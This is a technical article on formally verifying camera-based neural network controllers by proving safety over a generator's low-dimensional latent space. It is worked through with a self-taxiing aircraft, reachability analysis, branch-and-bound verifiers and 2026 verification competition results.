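# Verifying AI Controllers Through a Low-Dimensional Latent Model of Their Environment

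## Image-based controllers and what it means to verify them

An image-based controller is a program that turns camera images into control actions, such as a steering angle or a braking command. At least one part is usually a neural network, a function with many numerical weights that engineers fit to examples. Verifying such a controller means proving mathematically that the vehicle it controls stays out of danger from every starting point and under every condition within stated limits. Engineers can already do this for many controllers whose input is a few physical quantities. The same methods fail for images because each pixel is a separate input, and the computation needed to cover every combination grows steeply with the number of inputs. Since about 2021, several research groups have worked on avoiding this problem with a learned model that describes the environment using a few numbers.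 The possible values of these numbers form a *latent space*, and the proof covers that small space instead of the space of all images.

### The control loop of a taxiing aircraft

The field's usual example is an aircraft that steers itself along a runway. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) uses a simulated Cessna 208B that taxis at 5 metres per second with a camera on its right wing. Two numbers determine how the aircraft moves, and together they make up its *state*: the crosstrack position p, which is its distance left or right of the centre line, and the heading error θ, which is the angle between its nose and the direction of the runway. Everything else that changes the camera image belongs to the *environment*, including the light, the weather, skid marks and the aircraft's distance down the runway, which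 changes the painted markings in view but not how the aircraft steers.

One turn of the loop, in slightly relabelled notation from Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, is

s' = f(s, C(P(s, e))).

Here s is the state and e is the environment. P is perception, which includes the camera, the scene in front of it and any image processing. Its output P(s, e) is the *observation*. For the aircraft, this is a 200 × 360 colour image reduced to 8 × 16 grey pixels, or 128 brightness values. The controller C turns the observation into an action. The dynamics function f takes the current state and the action and gives s', the state one time step later.

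In the aircraft, C has two stages. A neural network estimates p and θ from the image, and a fixed rule then sets the steering angle to φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ. In each time step Δt of 0.05 seconds, p changes by vΔt sin θ and θ changes by (v/L)Δt tan φ, where v is the speed and L, the distance between the front and back wheels, is 5 metres. Suppose the aircraft is 2 metres off the centre line and points straight ahead, and the network estimates both numbers correctly. With angles in degrees, the rule gives a steering angle of about −1.5°. The controller runs once a second, so that angle stays fixed for twenty steps. By the time the next image arrives, the aircraft has turned about 1.5° towards the centre line and moved about 6 centimetres sideways.

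A wrong estimate changes the next state, and therefore the next image and estimate. Small errors can cancel out or build up over a run, and we can't tell which will happen from the network's accuracy on single images. The environment can also change between steps, so a run depends on both the starting state and the sequence of environments e₀, e₁, e₂, ….

### Testing some runs, proving all of them

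The ordinary way to check such a system is to run it many times. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) simulated more than 4,000 runs of TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that does the same job. Each run lasted 30 seconds, with a random starting position, heading, clouds, rain and time of day. The aircraft was supposed to come within 1.5 metres of the centre line in the first ten seconds and stay there. It did so in 55.2% of the runs, and in 9.1% it left the runway.

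The team traced the failures found in testing to the network's position estimates, because those failures disappeared when the controller received the true position instead. On clear afternoons, the aircraft's own shadow moved across the image and caused errors in the estimates. About 1,450 metres down the runway, an intersection with another runway hid the markings. Retraining the network on an evenly spread sample of conditions cut the share of runs that left the runway to 0.6%, but the new network still could not handle the intersection.

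Testing is very good at finding failures, and a directed search can be more effective than random sampling. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020), Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer trained a second program to choose disturbances to the images, rewarding it for finding the most likely sequence that makes the controller fail. Any failing run proves that the controller can fail, but finding none is much weaker evidence that it is safe. If some 4,000 random runs all succeeded, the failure rate would be below roughly 0.075% with 95% confidence, but only for conditions that occur in the same proportions as in the sample. A rare shadow missing from the sample could still cause a failure every time it appears. Althoff, Frehse and Girard point out in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (2021) that simulation gives no formal guarantee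 because nobody can simulate every scenario.

Verifying a controller means proving that, from every starting state in a given set and under every sequence of permitted environments, the system stays outside an unsafe region at each of a fixed number of time steps. For the aircraft, the unsafe region is anything more than 10 metres from the centre line. There are infinitely many possible runs, so a proof has to cover whole sets of them at once.

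### Reachable sets and one-sided answers

The *reachable set* is the set of all states the system can be in after a given time, from a given set of starting states. If the reachable sets for all time steps miss the unsafe region, the system is safe over that period. These sets usually can't be computed exactly. For many kinds of system, as Althoff and colleagues explain, no algorithm can decide in a finite number of steps whether a given state is reachable. Verifiers therefore compute an *overapproximation*, a set that is certain to contain the true reachable set but may be larger.

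A toy system with one state variable shows where the excess comes from. The controller always steers halfway back to zero, so the action is −0.5s and the next state is s − 0.5s. If s starts between −1 and 1, the next state lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A crude method first finds the range of the action, −0.5 to 0.5, and then adds it to the range of the state, which gives −1.5 to 1.5. That interval contains every true next state, but it also contains the outcome of steering further out from 1, which this controller never does.

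Suppose the unsafe region begins at 1.2. The computed interval overlaps this region even though no run reaches it, so the overlap does not prove that the system is unsafe. If the computed interval ended below 1.2, the true set inside it would too, and the system would be safe. *Power System CBFs* (2026), on the control of electricity grids, describes a certificate of this kind as "sound and one-sided". A method is *sound* if its verdict "safe" is never wrong. A sound method may still fail to recognise some safe systems, and a very loose one may never prove any system safe.

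An overapproximation can establish failure if, at some moment, the whole computed set lies inside the unsafe region, because every run from those starting states then fails. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, use this test to certify failures as well as safety. They also distinguish two reasons why a block of starting states, or *cell*, can stay undecided. The cell may contain both safe and failing starts, in which case no single computed set can settle it, or all its states may behave alike but the computed set is too wide.

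More often, proof of danger comes from a concrete failing run, as in testing. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) first simulate thousands of runs from each cell. They mark a cell *falsified* if any run fails, even though other states in it may be safe, and then try to prove the remaining cells safe. Their results show that undecided cells can nearly all be safe. On an emergency-braking problem with 10,000 cells, Cai and colleagues had left 3,868 undecided. Akinwande and colleagues settled every cell of the same model, and by subtraction 3,867 of those 3,868 were safe.

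A method that is sound in theory can still be unsound in software, because computers round their arithmetic. Akinwande and colleagues do not claim that their bounds hold against rounding errors inside the library that computes them. They compare results at two levels of precision to catch such errors, which is a sensible precaution but weaker than a proof.

### Generators, encoders and latent dimension

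All of this assumes that P is a known function, but for a real camera it is not. Cai and colleagues give the example of a requirement about all images with a car five metres ahead. The phrase is clear enough in conversation but has no exact mathematical meaning, because the image also depends on the car's appearance, the weather and everything else on the road.

The substitute is a *generator*, a network that turns a state into an image. It usually also takes *latent variables*, extra inputs that account for differences between images taken in the same state. The set of images it can produce for a distance of five metres is defined exactly, as the outputs of a known function over a known range of inputs. Several kinds of model can serve as the generator. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other, one to produce images and one to tell them from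 real ones. A variational autoencoder pairs a network that compresses images into short codes with one that rebuilds them, and is trained so that a random code also gives a plausible image. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until an image remains.

An *encoder* does the opposite, turning an observation, or a full state with many variables, into a point in the latent space.

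The *latent dimension* is how many numbers the learned model uses for its description. For a generator, the count here includes the state variables. Katz and colleagues generate a 128-pixel runway image from two state variables and two latent variables, or 32 pixels per number. The latent variables are meant to capture such things as how much of a centre-line dash is in view. Geng and colleagues generate 96 × 96 = 9,216 pixels from two state variables and no latent variables, or 4,608 pixels per number. The higher ratio does not make their model a better description of the world, because their generator produces exactly one image for each state and so cannot show the same state in different light.

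What the numbers stand for matters as well as how many there are. In the runway GAN the two latent variables range from −0.8 to 0.8, and nobody can say which weather or which stretch of paint a value of 0.3 corresponds to. Akinwande and colleagues instead trained a generator for colour images of a road whose single latent variable is the height of the sun, from 0° to 90°. A proof over that range covers a condition that an engineer can name. (They and Geng and colleagues call their generators "world models", a term that more often means a model that predicts what happens after an action.)

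### Two places for the learned model

In the work on cameras, the generator replaces the camera and the scene, and supplies images to the controller. With g for the generator and z for its latent variables, the loop becomes s' = f(s, C(g(s, z))), the *surrogate system*. The controller C keeps the weights it would have on the real aircraft. Together, the generator and controller form one network that takes four numbers as input and outputs a steering command, with the image as an intermediate layer. Tools built for controllers with few inputs can then analyse the loop and give results in metres and degrees.

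The proof concerns the generator's images. It would carry over to the real system if, for every state and every permitted environment, some value of z reproduced the camera's image exactly. Every real run would then also be a run of the surrogate system, and the surrogate's reachable set would contain the real one. None of the four groups that built these generators proves this condition. They compare generated images with recorded ones, and Cai and colleagues state that safety with the GAN does not guarantee safety in the world. Katz and colleagues trained their generator on a 200-metre stretch of runway, so a proof that relies on it does not cover an intersection like the one that threw TaxiNet off course. A generator may also produce images that no camera would record, so a failing run found on the surrogate needs checking before the failure is attributed to the controller.

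The other arrangement uses an encoder and does the proof in the latent space. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the general form. An encoder E compresses the full state x to a latent point z = E(x), and a decoder maps latent points back to full states. A latent dynamics model predicts how z changes under a given action, and a controller π chooses actions from z alone. On the real machine, π runs after the encoder, so the encoder is part of the controller as well as a tool for the proof. The verifier examines only the small loop formed by π and the latent dynamics.

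This proof is also about a model, and the difference between the model and the real system is harder to see because a latent point need not correspond to anything measured in metres or degrees. Lutkus and colleagues call a guarantee on the latent loop by itself "not immediately useful". The predicted motion of z may drift from the encoded motion of the real machine. The encoder also discards information, so it can map a safe state and a dangerous one to the same latent point, and a controller that acts on z alone cannot treat them differently.

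## Why the number of input dimensions decides whether a proof is feasible

A proof about every possible input has to cover the whole input space, most simply by dividing it into cells and checking them one at a time. Katz and colleagues divide the crosstrack position and the heading error of their taxiing aircraft into 128 intervals each, which gives 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. A computer that checked a thousand cells a second would finish in 16 seconds. Also dividing the generator's two latent variables into 128 intervals each would raise the number of cells to 128⁴, about 268 million, and the time to three days. Dividing each of the 128 pixels of the controller's input in the same way would give 128¹²⁸ cells, or about 5 × 10²⁶⁹.

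The pixel version remains infeasible even with coarser cells. For an image of only 128 pixels, which is very small, two intervals per pixel (dark and bright) still give 2¹²⁸ cells, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and the same computer would need about 10²⁸ years.

### How the number of cells grows

How fine the cells must be depends on how sharply the output can change. The *Lipschitz constant* L of a function is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. Take the distance between two inputs to be the largest difference in any one coordinate. Two points in a cell of width w are then at most w apart, so their outputs differ by at most Lw. To keep that difference within a tolerance ε, the cells can be at most ε/L wide. If every input has a range of width W, each range needs WL/ε intervals, and d inputs need

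N = (WL/ε)ᵈ cells.

Halving the tolerance doubles the number of intervals per input. That multiplies the number of cells by 4 in two dimensions, by 16 in four, and by 3.4 × 10³⁸ in 128.

This count applies to a verifier that knows only L and the function's values at the points it chooses to evaluate. Such a verifier can't skip cells, because a function with the same L could have a narrow peak inside any cell it skipped. Verifiers for neural networks do better because they use the network's weights, which often lets them check a large cell in one computation.

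The number of cells also depends on the base of the power. Putting a generator in front of the controller can raise the Lipschitz constant to as much as the product of the two networks' constants. If that made the base ten times larger, the count in four dimensions would grow ten-thousandfold, to about 2.7 × 10¹². But if the input range is so narrow that WL is no larger than ε, one cell is enough for any number of inputs. This is why proofs about tiny changes to a single photograph are feasible even when the photograph has 150,000 numbers. A controller has to be safe on every image it may receive, so verifying it requires a larger W.

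Methods that work with states face the same growth. In *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025) build a finite graph whose nodes are cells, with an arrow wherever one time step can lead from one cell to another. For a robot that steers using a laser scanner, they add every scanner reading to the state, because the next action depends on it. One of their test systems has 26 dimensions. Even ten intervals per dimension would give 10²⁶ nodes, so they build the graph in a learned latent space.

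Some proofs use a certificate instead of cells. One kind, a Lyapunov function, decreases along every run, which proves that the system settles down. Another, a barrier function, proves that no run leaves a safe set. But Lutkus and colleagues point out that nobody knows an efficient general method for constructing these functions, and that the available software becomes too slow for complex systems with many dimensions.

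### Writing down which images count

Even with unlimited computing power, it would still be hard to specify what to prove. The set of all 128-pixel images is easy to define, but nearly all of them are static. A controller trained on runway images may steer anywhere when given static, so the statement "the aircraft is safe for all images" is probably false, but for a reason that doesn't matter if the aircraft's camera never produces static. A useful statement must cover only realistic images, and images that "look like a runway", as Katz and colleagues put it, are as hard to define in pixels as images of a car five metres ahead.

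Engineers can write down a small neighbourhood of one recorded image, in which each pixel may change by up to a fixed amount. This describes sensor noise fairly well but a moving shadow badly, because a shadow changes some pixels a great deal and leaves the rest alone. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between verification programs, and one of the contest's problem sets has the same difficulty with camera movement. The camera slides along one axis or turns about another, so a single number describes each movement. The problem set turns that number into a lower and an upper limit for each of 5,376 pixel values. Every pixel can vary independently within its limits, while a real movement changes the pixels together, so the limits allow images that no camera position would produce.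 The movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

Realistic images do not fill any simple shape in pixel space. The pixel-by-pixel average of two photographs of a head, one turned left and one turned right, is a double exposure, not a head facing forward. A *convex* set contains the straight line between any two of its points, so any convex set that contains both photographs also contains the double exposure. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) use this example in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* to explain why the common fast methods, which enclose the possible values in convex sets, fail on large visible changes.

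In the latent space of a good generator, the point halfway between the two heads produces a head facing forward. A straight line or a box in latent space corresponds to a curved set of plausible images in pixel space. For the runway, the whole description is a lower and an upper limit on each of four variables: position, heading and the two latent variables.

### Proofs about classifiers over latent sets

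Mirman and colleagues applied this idea to image classifiers a year before the runway work. They encode a photograph of a face and its mirror image as two latent points and join the points with a straight segment. A decoder turns each point on the segment into a face at an intermediate angle. They aim to prove that a classifier, for example one that detects baldness, gives the same answer for all these faces.

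The segment passes through the decoder and the classifier layer by layer. Both networks use *ReLU* neurons, which leave a positive input unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Such a neuron bends the segment where its input crosses zero. Cutting the segment at every bend leaves straight pieces, and following all of them gives an exact answer. In the paper's small example, a chain of four segments becomes six after one ReLU layer. With many layers, the number of segments can grow exponentially.

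To limit that growth, Mirman and colleagues replace groups of short neighbouring pieces with a box that contains them. In the example, five of the six pieces go into one box, which leaves one box and one segment to follow. The method remains sound but can now fail to prove true statements, though it can still give a partial answer. The five pieces come from 60% of the original latent segment, and the classifier is right everywhere in the box, so it is right on at least 60% of the segment. The team reports handling networks with nearly 100,000 neurons.

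In *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications* (2023), Hanspal and Lomuscio objected to the role of the decoder because it makes the proof computationally demanding and can make it misleading. If a decoder cannot draw glasses, no face in the set wears them, and a successful proof may wrongly suggest that glasses do not affect the classifier.

The method leaves the decoder out of the proof. It splits the classifier into early layers, which turn an image into features, and later layers, which turn features into a classification. An invertible encoding network, attached after the early layers, maps features to latent points. The verifier runs a set of latent points backwards through the encoding network to find the matching features, then runs those features through the later layers. The set can be a segment between two encoded images, a range along an axis trained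 to represent one attribute such as viewing angle, or a small box around one encoded image.

One drawback of this latent space is that it has as many dimensions as there are features, which may be far more than four, because an invertible network has as many outputs as inputs. Another is that the classifier's own early layers help define the images on which the proof tests it, which could make the proof circular. Hanspal and Lomuscio reply that the early layers and the encoding network together are just one possible encoder. That answers the charge of circularity, but any encoder can miss some of the intended images, and they accept that their method does not solve this. They measure how well a latent set captures the intended variation but do not prove it.

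*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (2023) instead adjusts the generator so that separate features of an image vary smoothly along independent latent directions. A change in one feature then corresponds to a segment that existing verifiers can handle. *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* (2026) applies formal robustness proofs to networks that encode messages for transmission.

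By 2026, proofs over latent sets had also become standard test problems. One problem set in the competition feeds the output of a generator that slants handwritten digits into a digit classifier. The combined network has 792 inputs, but 784 of them are the pixels of a fixed image, so only eight vary. Six programs each settled all 72 cases.

### Network size still counts

A small latent space reduces the number of inputs, but the controller keeps all its neurons and the generator adds more. The runway generator alone has four hidden layers of 256 neurons. In 2017, Guy Katz (not the Katz of the runway work) and colleagues introduced the verifier Reluplex and proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a given property is *NP-complete*. A proposed violation is quick to check, but every known method for finding one or ruling one out takes exponential time in the worst case.

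The reason is that a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", and the task is to find values of 0 (false) and 1 (true) that satisfy every clause. One neuron can check this clause by computing

max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂ − (1 − x₃)),

which is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. Further neurons can check that each input is exactly 0 or 1. Any program that could always analyse such networks quickly could also solve these puzzles quickly, and nobody has found a way to do that.

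NP-completeness describes the hardest cases as networks grow, but many practical cases are easier. The 2026 competition included 100 puzzles of this kind with up to 100 variables, and Ladner and colleagues report that four programs solved them all. Programs have also become much better at older problems. The original tests of 45 small aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with five inputs and 300 neurons, took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three programs settled all 186 questions about these networks within a limit of about two minutes per question.

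The puzzle network has one input per variable, but a network with few inputs can also be hard to verify if it is deep. On the interval from 0 to 1, the function 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so two neurons fold the interval in half. Each further copy of this layer doubles the number of straight pieces, so twenty layers produce 2²⁰, about a million, from a single input and 40 neurons. An ordinary trained network need not fold its inputs so efficiently, but Mirman and colleagues observe that better generators produce more pieces. Realistic images therefore make verification harder even when the latent space is tiny.

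### Splitting inputs or splitting neurons

When the computed bounds for a cell are too loose to show whether the property holds there, a verifier can divide the problem and compute new bounds for each part. Unlike a uniform grid, this method, called *branch and bound*, does more work only where the bounds are inconclusive. The main design choice is what to divide.

Dividing the input means cutting the cell into smaller cells. Consider a neuron that adds up its inputs, each of which lies between 0 and 1. If it has two inputs, the range of its sum has width 2, and halving the range of one input reduces that width by a quarter, to 1.5. If it has 128 inputs, the same step reduces the width from 128 to 127.5, which is less than half a percent. Halving the range of every input produces 4 smaller cells when there are two inputs and 2¹²⁸ when there are 128.

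Dividing on a neuron avoids this dependence on the number of inputs. A ReLU neuron is *unstable* on a cell if its input can be either positive or negative there. Bounds lose precision at unstable neurons because one straight-line estimate has to cover both signs. The verifier can instead treat the two signs as separate cases, and in each case the neuron is exactly linear. With k unstable neurons there can be up to 2ᵏ cases, which is why Hanspal and Lomuscio wanted to keep the decoder and the early layers out of the computation.

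In a small latent space, splitting the input is usually better, because each split tightens the range of every neuron at once and a few splits can make many neurons stable. With thousands of pixels, each input split achieves almost nothing, and it is better to split the neurons that most hinder the proof. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, accordingly splits inputs for smaller networks and problems, and neurons for larger ReLU networks. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, splits both together. Katz and colleagues split the four inputs of their combined network until they knew the smallest and largest steering command in each cell to within 0.0001.

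The competition results show roughly how much splitting contributes. For the combined runway network, there were 59 true statements to prove about the steering output. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple program that computes bounds without splitting, proved 14. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, which uses the same family of bounds together with branch and bound, proved all 59.

### What current tools can handle

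The 2026 competition ran all programs on cloud computers of equal cost. A correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150. α,β-CROWN's results show that neither the number of inputs nor the network's size predicts difficulty by itself.

| Problem set | Inputs | Parameters | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runway generator and controller | 4 | 203,000 | 60 of 60 |
| Road-image generator and distance estimator | 5 | 500,000 to 68 million | 20 of 21 |
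| Small vision transformers, noise on photographs | 3,072 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier, noise on photographs | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

VGGNet16 has by far the most inputs and parameters, yet the winner proved every statement about it. Those statements concern small changes to single photographs, some to just one pixel, so the width W is tiny. The transformers are much smaller, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU, and their designers had already removed the cases a simple method could prove.

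The networks in the road-image set are the most similar to those in a camera-based control loop. A generator takes a distance and four latent variables and draws a car at that distance, in an image of 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 pixels. A second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier checks whether the estimate stays close to the requested distance when all five inputs vary within small ranges. α,β-CROWN settled 20 cases, proving 8 and finding a counterexample in 12. A second program, Vibecheck, had the same score.

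Sampling did worse on this set, even with only five inputs. The program SobolBox checks well-spread points for violations and reports "safe" if it finds none, a method Ladner and colleagues describe as unsound. It found valid counterexamples in ten of the twelve cases that have one, and the organisers penalised its answers to the other two.

"Safe" verdicts from the other programs also call for some caution. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but the competition has no equally direct way to check a claimed proof. One program, ACT, returned "safe" in all 200 transformer cases. The designers of that set had filtered out most cases with counterexamples, so it is a poor test of whether a program returns "safe" too readily. The organisers penalised ten of ACT's answers elsewhere in the competition, and they hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program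 can check.

Each competition question concerns one pass through a network over a limited range of inputs, but a proof about a moving vehicle needs many such answers. Katz and colleagues had to find the smallest and largest steering command in each of 16,384 cells, which makes 32,768 questions. At one minute per question, a single machine would need about 23 days.

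## Proving that a taxiing aircraft stays on the runway

Katz and colleagues introduced the surrogate system in their 2021 study of the taxiing Cessna. In the thesis defence *Safe Machine Learning-Based Perception via Closed-Loop Analysis*, Katz (2023) states the two questions the proof had to answer: whether the controller will ever guide the aircraft off the runway, and whether it will keep the aircraft near the centre line.

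### The controller and the images

The controller's neural network comes from *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer wanted a network small enough to verify, so they shrank the camera images before training it. They cropped out the sky and the aircraft's nose, reduced the rest to 128 × 256 greyscale pixels, and divided it into 128 squares of 16 × 16 pixels. They replaced each square with the average of its 16 brightest pixels, so white paint that covers only a sixteenth of a square still appears at full brightness. They then shifted all 128 values so that their average is 0.5, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Because of this shift, darkening every pixel by the same amount doesn't change the network's input. The network has 32 ReLU neurons in three hidden layers.

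Katz and colleagues trained the generator on 10,000 images in this format, taken in the flight simulator X-Plane 11 at random places along their 200-metre stretch of runway. Katz, Corso and Strong describe the stretch as "clean" in *CS236G_VerifyGAN*, the code of an earlier course project. The controller had a much broader training set of 51,463 images, from runs that weaved down the entire runway.

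Each of the 10,000 images comes with the aircraft's crosstrack position p, its heading error θ and its distance down the runway. The generator receives only p and θ, so the latent variables have to account for how the distance changes the markings in view.

### Training the generator

The generator is half of a *conditional GAN*. It takes p, θ and two random latent values and outputs 128 pixel values. The other half, the discriminator, takes an image together with a state and outputs the probability D that the image is a real one for that state. In the standard form of this training, the two networks pull the following quantity in opposite directions:

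V = E[log D(o, s)] + E[log(1 − D(g(s, z), s))].

Here o is a recorded image, s is the corresponding state, g(s, z) is a generated image, and E is the average over many examples. If the discriminator assigns real images a 0.9 probability of being real and generated ones 0.2, then V is log 0.9 + log 0.8, or about −0.33. If it can't tell them apart and assigns 0.5 to both, V falls to about −1.39. Training alternates between changing the discriminator's weights to raise V and changing the generator's weights to lower it.

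The word "conditional" refers to the state that both networks receive. If the discriminator received only the image, a flawless picture of the view from the centre line would pass even when the requested position was three metres to the left. The proof depends on the link between state and image, because the controller has to react to the aircraft's actual position.

This kind of training is often unstable. If the discriminator's output changes sharply from one image to the next, the generator gets little useful guidance on how to improve. The project's code therefore includes *spectral normalisation*, which divides each discriminator layer's weights by the largest factor by which that layer can stretch its input.

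### Copying the generator into a simpler network

The first generator was a deep convolutional GAN, which builds an image through layers of small repeated filters. This design suited images but not the verification tools, so the team trained a simpler network to imitate the generator, a step known as *distillation*. Training reduces the difference between the simpler network's output and the first generator's image for the same state and latent values. The first generator can produce as many training examples as needed. The simpler network has four hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons each.

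A distilled generator has the same gaps as the original network in what it can draw, and it may add errors of its own. *ZoPE* (Strong, Katz and colleagues, 2021), by the same team, measured such errors in a further compression by comparing a generator of this size with a copy that had only two layers of 128 neurons. For each state, it computed the largest possible difference between the two images, summed over all 128 pixels. The difference was roughly 10 to 20 over most of the state space, an average of 0.08 to 0.16 per pixel on a scale where black and white differ by 1. The runway proof is about the distilled generator, so differences from the original network do not invalidate the proof.

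Training used latent values between −1 and 1, but the proof covers only −0.8 to 0.8. The narrower range helps because the proof has to hold for every image in the range. A few odd images from the edge of the latent range hardly affect a generator's average quality, but even one can lead to an extreme steering command and widen the computed bounds for a whole cell. Networks also tend to be least accurate at the edge of their training range, where there are training examples on only one side.

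The cut removes 36% of the area of the latent square, since 0.8² = 0.64. The guarantee no longer covers camera images that only the removed outer part could reproduce.

### Joining the two networks

The generator's last layer computes 128 pixel values as weighted sums, and the controller's first layer takes weighted sums of those pixels. A weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so the two layers can be merged into one that doesn't compute the pixels. That leaves eight layers, the number Cai and colleagues give for the joined network. It has 1,056 ReLU neurons, 1,024 of them in the generator.

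For each of the 16,384 cells, the verifier has to find the smallest and largest steering angles that this network can command. Position and heading vary within the cell, while the latent variables vary over their whole range because the team did not divide the latent space. The resulting bounds hold for every image the generator can produce for any state in the cell.

The bounds come from a method called DeepZ, which passes sets of a particular shape through the network. A *zonotope* is the set of all points c + Gx, where c is its centre, G is a table of fixed numbers and each entry of x lies between −1 and 1. In two dimensions it is a polygon whose opposite sides are parallel. Weighted sums turn one zonotope into another without any loss. Only ReLU neurons whose input can have either sign cause an overapproximation. If the input a of such a neuron lies between l < 0 and u > 0, DeepZ replaces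 the output max(0, a) with

λa + μ + μe, where λ = u/(u − l), μ = −λl/2 and e lies between −1 and 1.

This strip between two parallel lines contains the bent graph of the neuron. Each neuron of this kind adds one new variable e.

A network with one input x between −1 and 1 shows why this works better than passing plain ranges. One neuron receives 1 + 2x, another receives 2 + x, and the output is the first neuron's result minus the second's. The first result lies between 0 and 3 and the second between 1 and 3, so plain ranges put the output between −3 and 2. The true range is −1.5 to 0. DeepZ keeps the second result as 2 + x, because that neuron's input is always positive, and replaces the first with 1.125 + 1.5x + 0.375e, where e is between −1 and 1. Subtracting 2 + x gives −0.875 + 0.5x + 0.375e, which lies between −1.75 and 0. Most of the gain comes from keeping track of x, which partly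 cancels in the subtraction.

Branch and bound removes the remaining excess. When the input range is split at 0, DeepZ finds the exact output range for each half, −1.5 to −1 on the left and −1 to 0 on the right. If the aim is to find the largest output, the search can discard the left half, because the output at the centre of the right half, x = 0.5, is −0.5, which is higher than anything the left half can produce. The search then keeps splitting the half that might still contain the maximum until the best value it has found and the highest value still possible differ by less than a tolerance.

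Strong and colleagues describe an optimiser that works this way on the joined runway network. It always splits the widest input range and tests the centre of each piece. The steering angle is a weighted sum of the network's two outputs, so a short formula gives its largest value over a zonotope. The optimiser solved 25 queries about the steering angle in 13.5 seconds on one processor core. Another method, which represented each neuron's sign as a yes-or-no variable and used a general-purpose solver, took 1,171 seconds at its best setting. At the optimiser's average of 0.54 seconds per query, the proof's 32,768 queries would take about five hours.

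### One cell, one second later

The grid runs from −11 to 11 metres and from −30° to 30°, and each cell is 0.172 metres wide and 0.469° high. One cell, for example, covers p between 2.062 and 2.234 metres and θ between 0° and 0.469°. If the network estimated both numbers perfectly, the control rule would give steering angles between −1.86° and −1.53° in this cell. Its estimates are imperfect and vary with the latent variables, so the verifier might return a wider range, such as −2.0° to −1.4°.

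Katz and colleagues do not state the length of the time step, so this example uses the timing that Cai and colleagues give for the same system, which is one image per second and twenty updates per second.

| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Position now | 2.062 m | 2.234 m |
| Heading now | 0° | 0.469° |
| Steering angle (assumed) | −2.0° | −1.4° |
| Heading after one second | −2.00° | −0.93° |
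| Position after one second | 1.98 m | 2.22 m |

The last two rows can be computed without a search because, within the relevant range of angles, a higher heading or steering angle always leads to a higher next heading, and a higher position or heading to a higher next position. The upper limits therefore come from the highest starting values and steering angle, and the lower limits from the lowest. The speed divided by the distance between the wheels is 1 per second, so a steering angle of −2.0° turns the aircraft by almost exactly 2.0° in a second.

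The result is a rectangle in the space of positions and headings that overlaps two columns and four rows of the grid, giving eight successor cells. It extends only 0.006° into the top row, but both cells it touches there count as successors, and the next step starts from all eight complete cells. The rectangle is also too large, because its top edge pairs the highest heading with the steering command for a different state in the cell. The cell that Cai and colleagues use as an example reaches 18 cells after one step of this method and 55 after two, so the real steering ranges are probably wider than the one assumed here.

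### Which starting states are safe

Once every cell has a list of successors, the question about the runway edge no longer involves images or neural networks. It concerns a finite graph with 16,384 nodes. The team answered it by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the cells that are already unsafe. Give a cell the value 1 if any part of it lies more than 10 metres from the centre line, and 0 otherwise. Then update every cell c by the rule

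V(c) ← max(V(c), the largest V(c′) among the successors c′ of c),

and repeat until no value changes. The first round marks all cells with an arrow into the unsafe region, the second marks those with an arrow into a newly marked cell, and so on. A value can only change from 0 to 1, so the process has to stop.

If a cell still has the value 0 at the end, all its successors also have the value 0, so an aircraft that starts there can never reach the edge. This proof covers any number of steps because the graph is finite. Following one set of states forwards would prove safety only for the steps computed, unless the set began to repeat.

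Katz calls the two groups "safe" and "potentially unsafe". The second group includes states from which no controller of this kind could keep the aircraft on the runway. Suppose the aircraft starts 9 metres from the centre line with its nose turned 20° towards the nearer edge. Even with perfect estimates, the control rule gives a steering angle of −15.5°, and with the timing used above the aircraft is off the runway after one second, 10.08 metres from the centre line. If it starts 5 metres out with a heading of 30°, it drifts to about 7.5 metres and then turns back. States close to an edge with the nose pointing outwards therefore cannot be proved safe.

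For the states between these and the proved ones, the method may be too coarse. It marks a safe cell if even one arrow leads from it to a cell that is already marked. That arrow may exist only because a rectangle overlapped a corner of the marked cell, so the analysis can't distinguish the safe cell from a dangerous one.

### Where the aircraft ends up

The second question requires a forward computation. It starts with all cells that overlap a set of starting states, collects their successors, then the successors of those, and so on. In their re-run, Cai and colleagues used the same starting set as the original study, with the aircraft up to 10 metres from the centre line and a heading error of up to 10°. About 5,200 cells cover these states.

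The computed set shrinks towards the centre line because the controller steers back strongly enough to outweigh the overestimate added at each step. Katz and colleagues found that the set stopped changing after 16 seconds. Since a given set of cells always has the same successors, the aircraft stays among those cells from then on. Cai and colleagues reported 22 seconds for their version of the same method. Their final set had 661 cells, 4% of the grid, and later methods have made it smaller.

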